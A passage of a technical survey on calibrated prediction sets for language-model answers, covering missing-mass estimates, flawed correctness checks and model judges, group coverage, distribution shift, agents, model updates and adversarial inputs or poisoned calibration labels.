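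CPQ uses scores for which lower is better. A sampled answer scores 1 minus its estimated probability, and "everything else" scores 2 minus the estimated missing mass. Every sampled answer therefore enters before "everything else" does for any question, and questions with the most missing mass get that element first. The method also decides when to stop drawing, by estimating how much one more draw would reduce the missing mass:

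reduction ≈ 2 · (number of answers that appeared exactly twice) / (number of draws)²

It stops when the reduction becomes small, with a cut-off chosen to keep the average number of draws within a budget.

With so few draws, the estimates are very rough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee that the Good–Turing estimate from N draws is, with probability at least 1 − γ, within

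1/N + 2.42 · √( ln(4/γ) / N )

of the true missing mass. For N = 20 and γ = 0.05 this is 1.18, which says nothing, since a probability can't be off by more than 1. Getting it down to 0.1 takes about 2,600 draws. As with any score, a poor estimate does not affect coverage, but it puts "everything else" in more sets.

Noorani and colleagues compared CPQ with conformal language modeling and SCOPE-Gen, after adding the same element to both and matching the average number of draws:

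| Task | Coverage target | CPQ | Conformal language modeling | SCOPE-Gen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geometric shapes | 60% | 7% | 40% | 38% |
| Arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) | 95% | 16% | 70% | 61% |
| Dates | 70% | 25% | 32% | 51% |

The last three columns give the share of sets that contained "everything else". The differences are large, but each task had at most 300 questions, and the 16 percent figure had a standard deviation of 14 points across random splits.

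#### What such a set means to a user

"Everything else" in a set is a warning that the right answer may not be among the listed candidates, so the user should look elsewhere. A set without it is an ordinary list of candidates. All the misses are among the sets without the warning, just as all the misses in claim filtering are among the non-empty answers. With 95 percent coverage, up to 6 percent of these sets are misses if 16 percent of all sets carry the warning, and up to 17 percent if 70 percent do.

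The missing mass is the probability that the next answer sampled from the model will be new, and it doesn't measure whether the model is wrong. In one of Azizi's examples, the question is which European city has the Museum of Bags and Purses, and the reference answer is Amsterdam. Of 50 answers from Qwen3-8B, 36 were Antwerp and 14 were Madrid. No answer appeared only once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is zero, even though the correct answer never appeared.

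Azizi tested several ways of deciding when to add such a label, in 29 combinations of model and dataset with a 90 percent target:

| Rule | Sets with the label | Share of those labels that were right | Coverage, counting correct labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained detector | 46% | 57% | 92% |
| Good–Turing estimate | 88% | 37% | 99% |
| CPQ's calibration step | 85% | 38% | 99% |

The label is correct if the reference answer was missing from the samples. CPQ's calibration step added the label to every set in 24 of the 29 combinations, probably because many failed questions had an estimated missing mass of zero and therefore the same score, so any threshold that covered one of them covered them all. Azizi used a fixed 50 answers instead of CPQ's rule for when to stop drawing, so the comparison tests only part of the method.

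The trained detector uses 15 features, such as how much the answers disagree and how often the model refuses. It needs labelled questions from other models or datasets. Given a random pair of one failed and one successful question, it ranked the failed one as riskier 78 percent of the time. Good–Turing did so 55 percent of the time, and chance would give 50 percent.

### Choosing a response

| Response | What it does | Guarantee |
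| --- | --- | --- |
| Draw more samples | Helps on questions where the model sometimes succeeds | PAC for sampling failures in SAFER |
| Accept a larger ε | Makes room for the failures | PAC under the counting rule, marginal in feasibility-aware prediction and MiRD |
| Abstain from the whole task | Returns no sets when no setting passes | PAC in conformal language modeling |
| Select the questions to answer | Leaves out questions where failure is likely | Marginal in Azizi's method |
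| Add "everything else" | Marks sets that may lack the answer | Marginal in CPQ and in Azizi's tests |

Sets that can include "everything else" are nested, so the counting rule can give them a PAC guarantee, as it can for Generative Prediction Sets. For selected questions, the developer can apply the counting rule to only the selected calibration questions, as long as the selection rule was fixed beforehand. Coverage on the selected questions still can't exceed 1 − ρ.

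Switching to a better model may be the best response, but it affects δ. A developer who tries three models on the same 500 questions and keeps whichever passes needs to correct for multiple testing, for example by giving each model a third of δ.

Suppose the developer with 30 failures in 500 can't change the model and still needs to meet a 5 percent target. The counting rule allows 16 misses, so "everything else" has to be in the sets for at least 14 of the 30 failed questions, even if no filter discards anything. A perfect detector would add it to only 14 sets, while one no better than chance would have to add it to about 233 of the 500.

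## Who or what decides that an answer is correct

The correctness check determines which questions count as sampling failures and what counts as a miss elsewhere in calibration. If the check passes wrong answers, the sets can meet a 90 percent coverage target and still lack a correct answer on far more than 10 percent of inputs. Quach and colleagues therefore explicitly assume that the check is a good proxy for quality. Coverage experiments cannot test this assumption if they use the same check for calibration and testing.

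### Common checks and their mistakes

| Check | Wrong answers it tends to pass | Correct answers it tends to reject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact match with a reference | Few, mainly where the reference is wrong | Other names, spellings and phrasings |
| Text overlap above a cut-off | Texts that differ from the reference by one decisive word | Paraphrases |
| Test suite | Programs that fail only on untested inputs | Programs that run slowly or format their output differently |
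| Human raters | Plausible answers outside the rater's knowledge | Answers the rater did not expect |
| Model judge | Errors that the judge shares with the model | Facts the judge does not know |

Overlap scores can be high for texts that contradict each other. "The lungs are clear" and "The lungs are not clear" have a ROUGE-L score of 0.89 because they share four words in the same order. Quach and colleagues required a score of only 0.4 to count a single sentence in an X-ray report as correct. For whole reports, they compared automatic labels of the findings, so a report that puts a finding on the wrong side of the chest can still match.

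Test suites miss errors on inputs that nobody thought to include. A function that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year passes tests on 2023 and 2024 but returns the wrong answer for 1900.

Quach and colleagues say the most reliable way to check an answer is to ask real users or take a majority vote of annotators with clear guidelines, but note that both are often expensive.

### What a false pass costs

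Let q be the share of inputs whose set contains no correct answer but at least one output that passes the check. Let r be the share whose set contains a correct answer although nothing in it passes. Then

true miscoverage = measured miscoverage + q − r

Calibration keeps the measured part at or below ε, and r cannot be negative, so true miscoverage is at most

ε + q

With ε = 0.10 and q = 0.04, it can reach 14 percent. More calibration data does not help, because it only makes the measured part more precise.

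The developer can estimate q by having people inspect the sets for some fresh questions. If 8 of 200 sets are false successes, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on q is 7.1 percent at 95 percent confidence, so the developer can claim true miscoverage of at most 17.1 percent. If the developer instead calibrated on human judgements of those 200 questions, they could use the counting rule to certify miscoverage of at most 10 percent with up to 12 misses. But people might have to read all 20 sampled answers to a difficult question, whereas inspecting a set often requires reading only one answer.

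### Why larger sets are more exposed

A set counts as a success if a single output passes, so every wrong output is another chance for the check to make a mistake. If the check passes each wrong output with probability f, independently of the others, the chance that it passes at least one of k wrong outputs is

1 − (1 − f)^k

For f = 0.02, this is 2 percent for one output, 10 percent for five and 33 percent for 20.

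Larger sets also contain a correct answer more often, which works in the other direction, but only until sampling failures stop falling. Take the earlier example in which the model has no chance of answering 10 percent of the questions. Suppose the software returns every sample, and the check passes 2 percent of wrong answers and all correct ones:

| Draws per question | True miscoverage | Measured miscoverage | q |
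| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 21.8% | 19.7% | 2.1% |
| 20 | 12.4% | 8.3% | 4.1% |
| 50 | 10.1% | 3.7% | 6.4% |
| 100 | 10.0% | 1.3% | 8.7% |

A developer with a 5 percent target would conclude that 50 draws are enough, but no number of draws can meet that target. In practice, a model often repeats the same wrong answer, and the check then tends to pass all the copies or none. This slows the growth of q, but q usually still grows.

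### When the check is too strict

A check that rejects some correct answers but never passes a wrong one has q = 0. Quach and colleagues prove that the guarantee then holds for actual correctness as well as for passing the check, so a developer who can't get a perfect check should prefer a strict one.

A check that rejects correct answers makes the prediction sets larger. With 500 calibration questions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the counting rule allows at most 38 misses. Suppose each question has only one reference answer, phrased one way, and on 20 questions the check rejects every correct answer the model gives. Only 18 misses are left for all the other questions, so the threshold has to be lower. If the check wrongly fails 39 questions, no threshold satisfies the rule, even if the model answered every question correctly.

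Some experiments suggest that random label errors in both directions also make a method more cautious. *IntroConformal* (2026) filters claims that a model makes about images, with a 10 percent error target. Randomly flipping 15 percent of the calibration labels raised abstention from 25 to 77 percent and lowered the true error from 5.4 percent to below 0.1 percent. *SCOPE* (2026), which certifies a model's choice between two responses, also stayed within its error target with up to 20 percent of labels flipped, though in many cases it then accepted almost nothing.

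The reason is that most accepted verdicts are right, so most flips turn a right verdict into an apparent error. If the true error rate is e and a share φ of labels is flipped, the apparent rate is

e + φ(1 − 2e)

With e = 5 percent and φ = 20 percent, this is 23 percent.

This reassurance does not apply to sets of several answers, because a set appears to succeed if even one wrong answer is marked correct. If all 20 answers in a set are wrong and each has a 5 percent chance of being marked correct, the set counts as a success 64 percent of the time.

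### RisCoSet's shortcut

Calibrating RisCoSet, the partial-program method of Xu and colleagues, means running tests on many sampled programs. To reduce this work, they also propose accepting the programs in which the model is most confident without running them:

1. Sample programs for every calibration task and give each an uncertainty score.
2. Run the tests on a random tenth of the programs.
3. For each possible cut-off, use these results to compute an upper bound on the share of all sampled programs that would be wrongly accepted.
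4. Choose the highest cut-off whose bound is at most η, the label error that the developer will tolerate.
5. Accept every program below the cut-off and test the rest.

Their bound on true miscoverage is

ε + η(1 − ε)

or equivalently, coverage is at least (1 − ε)(1 − η). On MBPP, with 80 samples per task and ε = 0.1, they found:

| Label error η | Promised coverage | Measured coverage | Test runs saved | Code removed |
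| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 85.5% | 88.5% | 12.0% | 71.8% |
| 0.1 | 81.0% | 82.9% | 29.4% | 50.6% |
| 0.2 | 72.0% | 74.1% | 57.6% | 27.8% |
| 0.3 | 63.0% | 66.5% | 84.4% | 3.4% |

The templates keep more code as η rises because the real target becomes looser. At η = 0.3 they are almost complete programs, but a third of them contain no correct program. A developer who wants 90 percent coverage has to lower ε to 5.3 percent when η = 0.05, and cannot reach that coverage when η = 0.1.

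The proof also relies on the strong assumption that every accepted program is equally likely to fall inside the template, independently of the others. But the template comes from the model's first attempt, and the untested programs are those in which the model was most confident. If the model confidently repeats one mistake, the template is especially likely to contain the wrong programs. With 80 samples per task, η = 0.1 allows an average of eight wrongly accepted programs per task, and one of them inside the template is enough for a false success. In the worst case, q could therefore be far above 10 percent. Measured coverage stayed above the guaranteed level, so the assumption may have caused little error on this dataset.

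Xu and colleagues treat test results as the truth, so programs that pass an incomplete test suite add to q even without the shortcut.

### How often model judges are wrong

When there are too many free-text answers for people to check, developers often use a second language model as a judge. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, measured how often four open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters misjudged short factual answers. The judges did not see a reference answer. They judged first from memory and then with three web search results:

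| Dataset | Wrong verdicts from memory | Wrong verdicts with search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 22–32% | 14–22% |
| NQ-Open (questions from Google searches) | 36–48% | 21–31% |
| PopQA | 32–56% | 12–25% |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 32–46% | 22–32% |

The worst result, 56 percent, came from Qwen3-8B judging its own answers. In another case, a model answered that Steve Carell voiced a character in *SpongeBob SquarePants*, and the judge, Qwen3-14B, called this "a well-documented fact". The judge corrected its verdict after the search results named Johnny Depp.

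These figures include both false passes and false rejections, but only false passes contribute to q. Calibration questions usually come with a reference answer, which makes judging easier, and the leading commercial models would probably make fewer mistakes than these small ones. Even so, an error rate of 10 percent per output would be much too high for sets of 20.

The figures also depend on Qwen2.5-7B, the model that decided whether each answer matched the reference. Badshah and colleagues tried other ways of deciding this in a test with a 20 percent error limit. On NQ-Open, Qwen3-14B could give a certified verdict on 81 percent of answers when Qwen2.5-7B decided which were correct, 11 percent with exact match and none with word overlap. They attribute the gap to valid answers that string matching rejects. This is plausible, but the two Qwen models may also share mistakes because they come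 from the same family, which would make Qwen3-14B look like a better judge than it is.

### Certifying a judge

Badshah and colleagues let the judge abstain, and they put a PAC limit on the error rate among the verdicts it gives, as earlier methods do for single answers. The system accepts the judge's first verdict if its uncertainty is below one threshold. Otherwise it searches the web, asks the judge again, and accepts the second verdict if its uncertainty is below another threshold. People judge the remaining answers.

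With a 20 percent limit, search raised the share of its own NQ-Open answers that Qwen3-8B could rule on from 7 percent to 82 percent. With a 5 percent limit, no judge could rule on more than 21 percent of the answers in any dataset when the uncertainty came from its own probabilities for "true" and "false". Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B to predict whether its verdicts were right raised the share it could rule on from zero to 71 percent on PopQA, but the share was 2 percent or less on the other three datasets.

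The main results are not fully certified because the software searches over pairs of thresholds and tests each at the full δ, while the proof covers only a pair fixed in advance. Average error rates were within the limits, but averages give little information about δ. With a Bonferroni correction, the 82 percent falls to 5 percent. Badshah and colleagues consider this correction very loose because neighboring thresholds accept nearly the same answers. Choosing the order of the tests on separate data, as in Pareto testing, would probably lower the figure much less.

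Other methods provide a marginal guarantee for a judge. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) combines several noisy judges and can return a set of possible verdicts. If the set contains both "correct" and "wrong", the developer can keep the check strict by counting the answer as wrong.

### Certifying the labels

A developer can also certify the calibration labels. Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, use AI labels where the model is confident and expert labels elsewhere. They use a random sample of expert labels to choose the confidence cut-off so that, with high probability, the share of wrong labels in the whole dataset is below a chosen limit. Xu and colleagues adapted their shortcut from this procedure.

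Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees*, certify only a selected part of the dataset. They compare the model's uncertainty about each new label with its uncertainty about labels known to be wrong, and keep the label if the new uncertainty is unusually low. On difficult mathematics problems with a 5 percent limit on errors, 4.72 percent of the selected labels were wrong, versus 11.32 percent for another method. The guarantee holds only on average, so a single batch may exceed the limit. The selected questions may also be easier than the rest, in which case calibrating on them alone would make the threshold too high.

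Certified labels limit q only if the developer counts errors per question. Suppose each question has 20 labelled outputs and 5 percent of all labels are wrong. That averages one wrong label per question, so in the worst case every question has a false pass. To guarantee that q is at most 4 percent using only the error rate over all labels, that rate would have to be at most 0.2 percent.

It is better to certify one label per question, the score S of the best acceptable answer. If at most 1 percent of these labels are wrong in a set of 500, at most five questions can be wrongly counted as successes at any threshold. The developer can then keep the 10 percent guarantee for true correctness by allowing 33 measured misses instead of 38. The probability that this guarantee fails is at most δ plus the failure probability of the labelling procedure.

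## Groups of inputs, changed inputs and adversaries

Even with perfect correctness labels, coverage is an average over one distribution of inputs, so it can be high overall but low on hard questions. For example, sets that cover 99 percent of the easiest nine tenths of questions and 19 percent of the hardest tenth have overall coverage of 91 percent. If the share of hard questions rises to a third, overall coverage falls to 72 percent.

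Coverage was also uneven in the spam experiment, in which Vovk calibrated a classifier for a 5 percent error rate. On average over eight random splits, the prediction sets missed the correct label for 3.64 percent of ordinary emails and 9.06 percent of spam.

### Why exact coverage for every input is out of reach

A developer might want 90 percent coverage on every single question, whatever the distribution of questions and answers. Vovk proves that a rule with this property must return enormous sets. The idea is to compare the real world with an imaginary one:

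1. Take a question so rare that the calibration set almost certainly does not contain it, and any possible answer y, however absurd.
2. Imagine a second world that differs from the real one only in that y is the correct answer to this question.
3. In the second world, the set for this question must contain y at least 90 percent of the time.
4. The calibration data almost always look the same in both worlds, so the rule produces the same sets. In the real world, too, the set must contain y about 90 percent of the time.

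Since y could be any answer, every answer has to be in the set about 90 percent of the time. For a classifier with 1,000 labels, the average set has at least 900 of them.

Strictly, the theorem applies to inputs whose individual probability is zero, such as measurements on a continuous scale, but it makes little difference that prompts are discrete. If a particular prompt has a one-in-a-million probability, the chance that it appears among 500 calibration questions is at most 0.05 percent, and the set must still contain each answer at least 89.95 percent of the time.

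Approximate coverage for each input is possible under further assumptions. In *Generative Score Inference for Multimodal Data*, Tian and Shen (2026) train a diffusion model to predict the distribution of the correct answer's score for each input. They use scores simulated from this model to set each input's threshold. The error in coverage is at most a small simulation error plus the distance between the predicted and true score distributions. That distance is hard to check for a single input, which usually has only one observed score. Tian and Shen use a validation set to correct the remaining bias, but only on average across inputs.

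### A threshold for each group

A more modest goal is to guarantee coverage within each of a few groups, such as medical questions or questions in Polish. The developer divides the calibration set by group and applies the counting rule to each group separately. When Vovk calibrated separately for email and spam, the error rates were 5.10 percent for email and 5.15 percent for spam. The groups can have different targets, which is useful for spam filters because losing a real email is worse than letting some spam through.

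Vovk could group messages by their true label because a classifier has few enough labels to test each one. For generated text, the developer usually has to use groups that the software can identify from the input.

Setting a separate threshold for each group takes a lot of data. Suppose a developer has 500 calibration questions, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. A single threshold can miss up to 38. With five groups of 100, each threshold can miss up to four, for a total of 20. For all five guarantees to hold at once with 95 percent probability, each group gets δ = 0.01 and can miss only three, for a total of 15. With 20 groups, the same joint guarantee would require at least 57 questions per group, even with no misses. Vovk advises against categories with fewer than about 100 examples.

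*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) arranges groups of questions in a tree for systems that either answer or abstain. The top level contains all questions, and lower levels divide them by subject and difficulty. The system first applies the threshold for the most specific group. If the question does not pass, the system applies the threshold for a broader group.

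The experiments tested models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. When the mix of groups changed moderately, a single threshold exceeded the error limit in up to 47 percent of trials. On a set of school science questions, the tree never exceeded the limit in 500 trials for two of the three models, but the share of questions those models answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder test, the same two models either abstained on everything or still slightly exceeded the limit in the worst group. The proof has a gap because the method picks the loosest passing threshold from up to 100 without the correction for multiple testing that abstention rules need.

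#### Thresholds that vary with the question

In *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, Ye, Pan and Li (2026) let the threshold vary with features of the question, such as how much the sampled answers disagree. They fit this relationship on the calibration set, and hard questions get a looser threshold than easy ones. If the features only indicate group membership, the method guarantees coverage in each group. With other features, it guarantees coverage for certain weighted averages of inputs, which need not match any particular group.

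Using an 8-billion-parameter model, they compared a single threshold with the more cautious version of their method:

| Task and target | Threshold | Overall coverage | Worst group | Answers per set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA, 75% | Single | 74.9% | 56.7% | 1.08 |
| TriviaQA, 75% | Varies with the question | 75.3% | 74.6% | 1.32 |
| GSM8K, 95% | Single | 95.1% | 79.9% | 4.73 |
| GSM8K, 95% | Varies with the question | 95.2% | 88.8% | 4.59 |

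On TriviaQA, an extra quarter of an answer per set nearly eliminated the shortfall. On GSM8K, the worst of five difficulty groups remained about six points below the target. The features there were a smooth function of difficulty, so the theory promised nothing for those five groups. (Picking the worst of several measured values also tends to exaggerate the shortfall.)

The high-probability result from Ye and colleagues bounds average coverage over all inputs, although they call it a conditional guarantee. The group guarantee is marginal. A developer who needs a PAC guarantee for each group can apply the counting rule within each group.

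### When the mix of inputs changes

Group guarantees also protect against changes in the proportions of the groups, because if every group has at least 90 percent coverage, so does any mixture of them. A developer who uses a single threshold has to correct for such changes.

Park and colleagues give a PAC method for covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the correct answers to any given input do not. It needs labelled calibration data from the old distribution and unlabelled inputs from the new one. Let p(x) be the probability of input x in the old distribution and q(x) its probability in the new one. The importance weight is

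w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

Suppose 800 of 1,000 calibration questions are about geography and 200 are about medicine, but half of users' questions are now medical. If a threshold's miss rate is 5 percent on geography and 25 percent on medicine, its overall miss rate rises from 9 percent on the old mix to 15 percent on the new one. Dividing each topic's new share by its old share gives weights of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for geography and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for medicine.

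The method uses these weights to turn the old calibration set into a sample from the new distribution, a technique called rejection sampling:

1. Find the largest weight, b. Here it is 2.5.
2. Keep each calibration question with probability w(x)/b. This keeps every medical question and a quarter of the geography questions, or about 200 of each.
3. Apply the counting rule to the questions that remain.

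The remaining questions have the same distribution as the new ones, so the original proof applies. But only about 1,000/b = 400 are left, so the rule allows 29 misses among 400 (7.3 percent) instead of 84 among 1,000 (8.4 percent). If some new questions are 100 times as common as before, only about ten calibration questions remain, too few for a 90 percent target. If a type of question never appeared before, its weight is infinite and the method cannot be used.

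#### Uncertain weights

Nobody knows the exact weights for free text, so Park and colleagues estimate an interval for each one. They train a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones, sort the inputs into ten bins by the classifier's output, and count the old and new inputs in each bin. Clopper–Pearson intervals for the share of old inputs and the share of new inputs that fall into a bin give a lower and an upper limit on the weight in that bin.

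The method then assumes the worst case within these limits. For each threshold, it gives the calibration questions missed at that threshold their highest possible weight and the others their lowest. Suppose the weight is between 2.2 and 2.8 for medicine and between 0.55 and 0.70 for geography. With b = 2.8, the method keeps a missed medical question with certainty but a successful one with probability 0.79. Misses therefore count for more, and the threshold has to be lower. The developer divides δ between the intervals and the counting rule.

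The guarantee depends on the weights being nearly constant within each bin. Ensuring this for complex inputs could take exponentially many bins, so using ten bins is a heuristic.

Park and colleagues tested the method on images with 345 possible labels. They calibrated on a mixture of six styles of image and tested on one style at a time, with ε = 0.1:

| New images | Miss rate, no correction | Labels per set | Miss rate, corrected | Labels per set |
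| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same mixture | 9.4% | 10.5 | 7.0% | 17.0 |
| Quick drawings | 6.9% | 5.9 | 6.7% | 6.1 |
| Clip art | 10.5% | 10.2 | 6.0% | 25.7 |
| Sketches | 14.2% | 13.1 | 7.8% | 40.3 |
| Infographics | 36.3% | 36.4 | 7.8% | 216.4 |

The correction met the target throughout, but the sets for infographics contained well over half the labels. Even when nothing had changed, allowing for uncertainty in the weights made the sets about 60 percent larger. A version that treated similar binned estimates as exact gave smaller sets but exceeded the limit on three of the six styles. *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift* (2022) also uses rejection sampling but corrects the estimated miss rate for errors in the weights, which gives an approximate guarantee.

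The method needs only a hit or miss for each calibration question, so in principle it also works for sets of generated answers. It does not help when the correct answers change. "Nur-Sultan" was the right answer to the question about Kazakhstan's capital in 2021 but has been wrong since 2022. Reweighting the questions cannot correct for this, so the developer has to update the reference answers.

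### Changed labels and new tasks

In label shift, the frequencies of the correct labels change, but the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (Si, Park and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a pandemic in which a disease becomes more common but its symptoms do not change.

The new frequencies can be worked out from the classifier's predictions. Suppose 10 percent of the calibration messages were spam, and the classifier flags 80 percent of spam and 5 percent of ordinary email. If it now flags 35 percent of all messages, the new share of spam s satisfies

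0.80 · s + 0.05 · (1 − s) = 0.35

so s is 40 percent. Spam gets a weight of 0.4/0.1 = 4, and email gets 0.6/0.9 = 0.67. With more labels, this becomes a system of linear equations. Si and colleagues put an interval around every estimated number, carry the intervals through the solution, and use the resulting limits on the weights as in covariate shift.

In a test on news articles in four categories, the share of one category rose from 7.7 to 62.5 percent. The method met its 5 percent error target. Methods that ignored either the shift or the uncertainty in the weights were not guaranteed to meet the target and missed it in several experiments. When the shift was small and data were limited, the corrected sets could be unnecessarily large. The method needs K(K + 1) intervals for K labels, which is 20 for four categories but over a million for 1,000, so it is better suited to classification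 than to open-ended answers.

*PAC Prediction Sets for Meta-Learning* deals with developers who keep moving to new tasks, such as new regions or groups of patients, and have only a few labelled examples of each. Its guarantee has a third level:

P( P( coverage on a new task ≥ 1 − ε ) ≥ 1 − α ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here α is the share of new tasks on which the sets may fall short. The method first calibrates a threshold on each of many earlier tasks, with a failure probability of α/2. It then applies the counting rule to those thresholds to choose a threshold low enough that at most a share α/2 of new tasks would need a lower one. It uses the few examples from the new task to adapt the score, but not the threshold.

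With ε = α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this takes at least 59 earlier tasks with 29 labelled examples each. With exactly 59, the method has to use the lowest of the 59 thresholds, so one unusually hard task would enlarge the sets for all later ones. The earlier tasks must also be a random sample from the same source as the new ones, so data from ten hospitals in one city, for instance, may be a poor guide to a hospital abroad.

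### Language models moved to another subject

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, measured coverage when a threshold calibrated on one subject is used on another. They used 17 subjects from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and tested all 272 ordered pairs with 16 open models. The target was marginal coverage of 90 percent. Every model fell well below the target on some pairs, and several fell below it on more than half.

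Their repair converts each question into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. A classifier then estimates how typical each calibration question is of the new subject, and the software gives more weight to typical questions when it sets the threshold. Median coverage rose for all 16 models, most where it had been lowest, and the sets became modestly larger.

The guaranteed coverage is 90 percent minus a term that depends on how differently the scores behave in the two subjects. A developer cannot measure this term without labelled questions from the new subject. The method also needs a batch of unlabelled questions from that subject. The experiments cover only multiple choice, and the models tested, such as Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, are far behind current ones, so the coverage loss may be different now. A better model could still lose coverage, since its scores can be higher in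 one subject than in another.

If a developer can get even 100 labelled questions from the new subject, calibrating on those is simpler and gives a PAC guarantee without any assumption about the shift.

### Conversations, agents and model updates

The counting rule also needs independent calibration questions, and turns in the same conversation are rarely independent. Suppose a developer has 500 questions from 50 conversations of ten turns each, and all the turns in a conversation succeed or fail together. The rule for 500 questions allows 38 misses, so up to three conversations can fail. If the true miss rate is 10 percent, the chance of three or fewer failures in 50 conversations is 25 percent, five times the δ the developer intended.

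One solution is to draw one turn at random from each conversation. The developer then has 50 independent questions and may allow one miss. Coverage now applies to a random turn in a random conversation, so if each conversation has ten turns, 90 percent coverage still allows one miss in every conversation. A developer who cares about whole conversations should count a conversation as a miss if any of its sets lacks an acceptable answer.

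AI agents create a further difficulty because their actions affect later inputs. When a coding agent picks a program from a prediction set, its choice affects which error message it gets and so which problem it faces next. Changing the threshold can therefore change the distribution of inputs, so the agent's failure rate at one threshold can't be determined from logs collected at another. A looser threshold can also turn a success into a failure.

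The developer can still treat each complete task as one calibration input. To do this, the developer runs the agent on a sample of independent tasks with each candidate threshold, counts the failed tasks, and uses Learn Then Test to choose among the thresholds. The guarantee then covers new tasks from the same source, as long as one task does not affect the next. An agent that keeps a memory between tasks or changes a shared database may break this condition.

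A model update can invalidate a threshold even if users ask the same questions. If the new model is more confident, a threshold of 0.07 may admit different answers. Salem and colleagues found their abstention method robust to quantization, which compresses a model by storing its numbers less precisely. However, they had to recalibrate to restore the guarantee after the prompt format changed. Developers who use another company's model may not know when it changes, so a fixed version is safer.

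The developer can recalibrate with the same questions but has to check the new model's answers and divide δ among the versions. With 500 questions and ε = 0.1, dividing a total δ of 0.05 evenly among five versions lowers the number of questions each threshold may miss from 38 to 34.

This works only if the calibration results do not influence the updates. If engineers look at the missed questions and train the next version to answer them, the calibration set becomes training data and the developer needs new questions. Choosing prompts by their results on the calibration questions causes the same problem unless the developer corrects for multiple testing.

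### Adversaries

An adversary can choose inputs instead of drawing them at random, so the guarantee no longer applies. With 90 percent coverage, someone who tries random questions will need ten attempts on average to find one whose prediction set contains no correct answer, and can then repeat that question or share it. Coverage on the attacker's questions can be zero even if the calibration was done correctly.

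If attackers write at most 5 percent of the inputs, they can add at most 5 percentage points to overall miscoverage. A developer who wants 90 percent coverage overall can therefore calibrate for 95 percent on ordinary inputs. With 500 calibration questions and δ = 0.05, this reduces the number of allowed misses from 38 to 16. The attackers' own questions still have no coverage guarantee.

Robust prediction sets guarantee more, but only against limited changes to an input, such as an attacker slightly altering each pixel of an image. If no permitted change can move any answer's score by more than Δ, the developer can calibrate as usual and then lower the threshold by Δ. An acceptable answer that passed the old threshold before the attack will pass the new one afterwards, so the PAC guarantee still holds.

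Lowering the threshold by Δ to allow for changed inputs makes the prediction sets larger. In the Kazakhstan example, a threshold of 0.4 admits only "Astana". With Δ = 0.15, the threshold falls to 0.25, and the set for the unaltered question also includes "Almaty", whose probability is 0.27. If Δ were 0.4, the threshold would be zero and the set would include every text. The guarantee is therefore useful only when small changes to the input have small effects on the scores.

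Language models often lack this property, and it is hard to define a small change to text. Adding "not" changes one word but may reverse the correct answer. A developer can instead specify a procedure that generates, say, ten rewordings of any question that keep its meaning. A calibration question then counts as a success only if the sets for all ten contain an acceptable answer. The guarantee holds whichever of the ten an attacker picks, but it doesn't cover other rewordings. Succeeding on all ten is harder than succeeding on one, so the threshold usually has to be lower.

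Park and colleagues' image experiments included one attack, which they treated as a known covariate shift. Small changes to the pixels made a standard network misclassify 99.97 percent of the images. Retraining with unlabelled attacked images reduced the network's error to 28 percent. With the retrained network, ordinary calibration gave a miss rate of 9.0 percent with 5.5 labels per set, and the corrected method gave 4.9 percent with 13.9 labels. Most of the protection therefore came from retraining. The attack was designed against the original network, so the result doesn't cover an attacker who adapts to the defence.

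Attackers may also tamper with the calibration data, for example by submitting false ratings that mark wrong answers as correct. As with other labelling errors, the developer can allow for this by lowering the limit on measured misses. If attackers can falsify at most ten of 500 calibration results, the limit falls from 38 to 28. If they can falsify 39, this adjustment fails because the limit would fall below zero.
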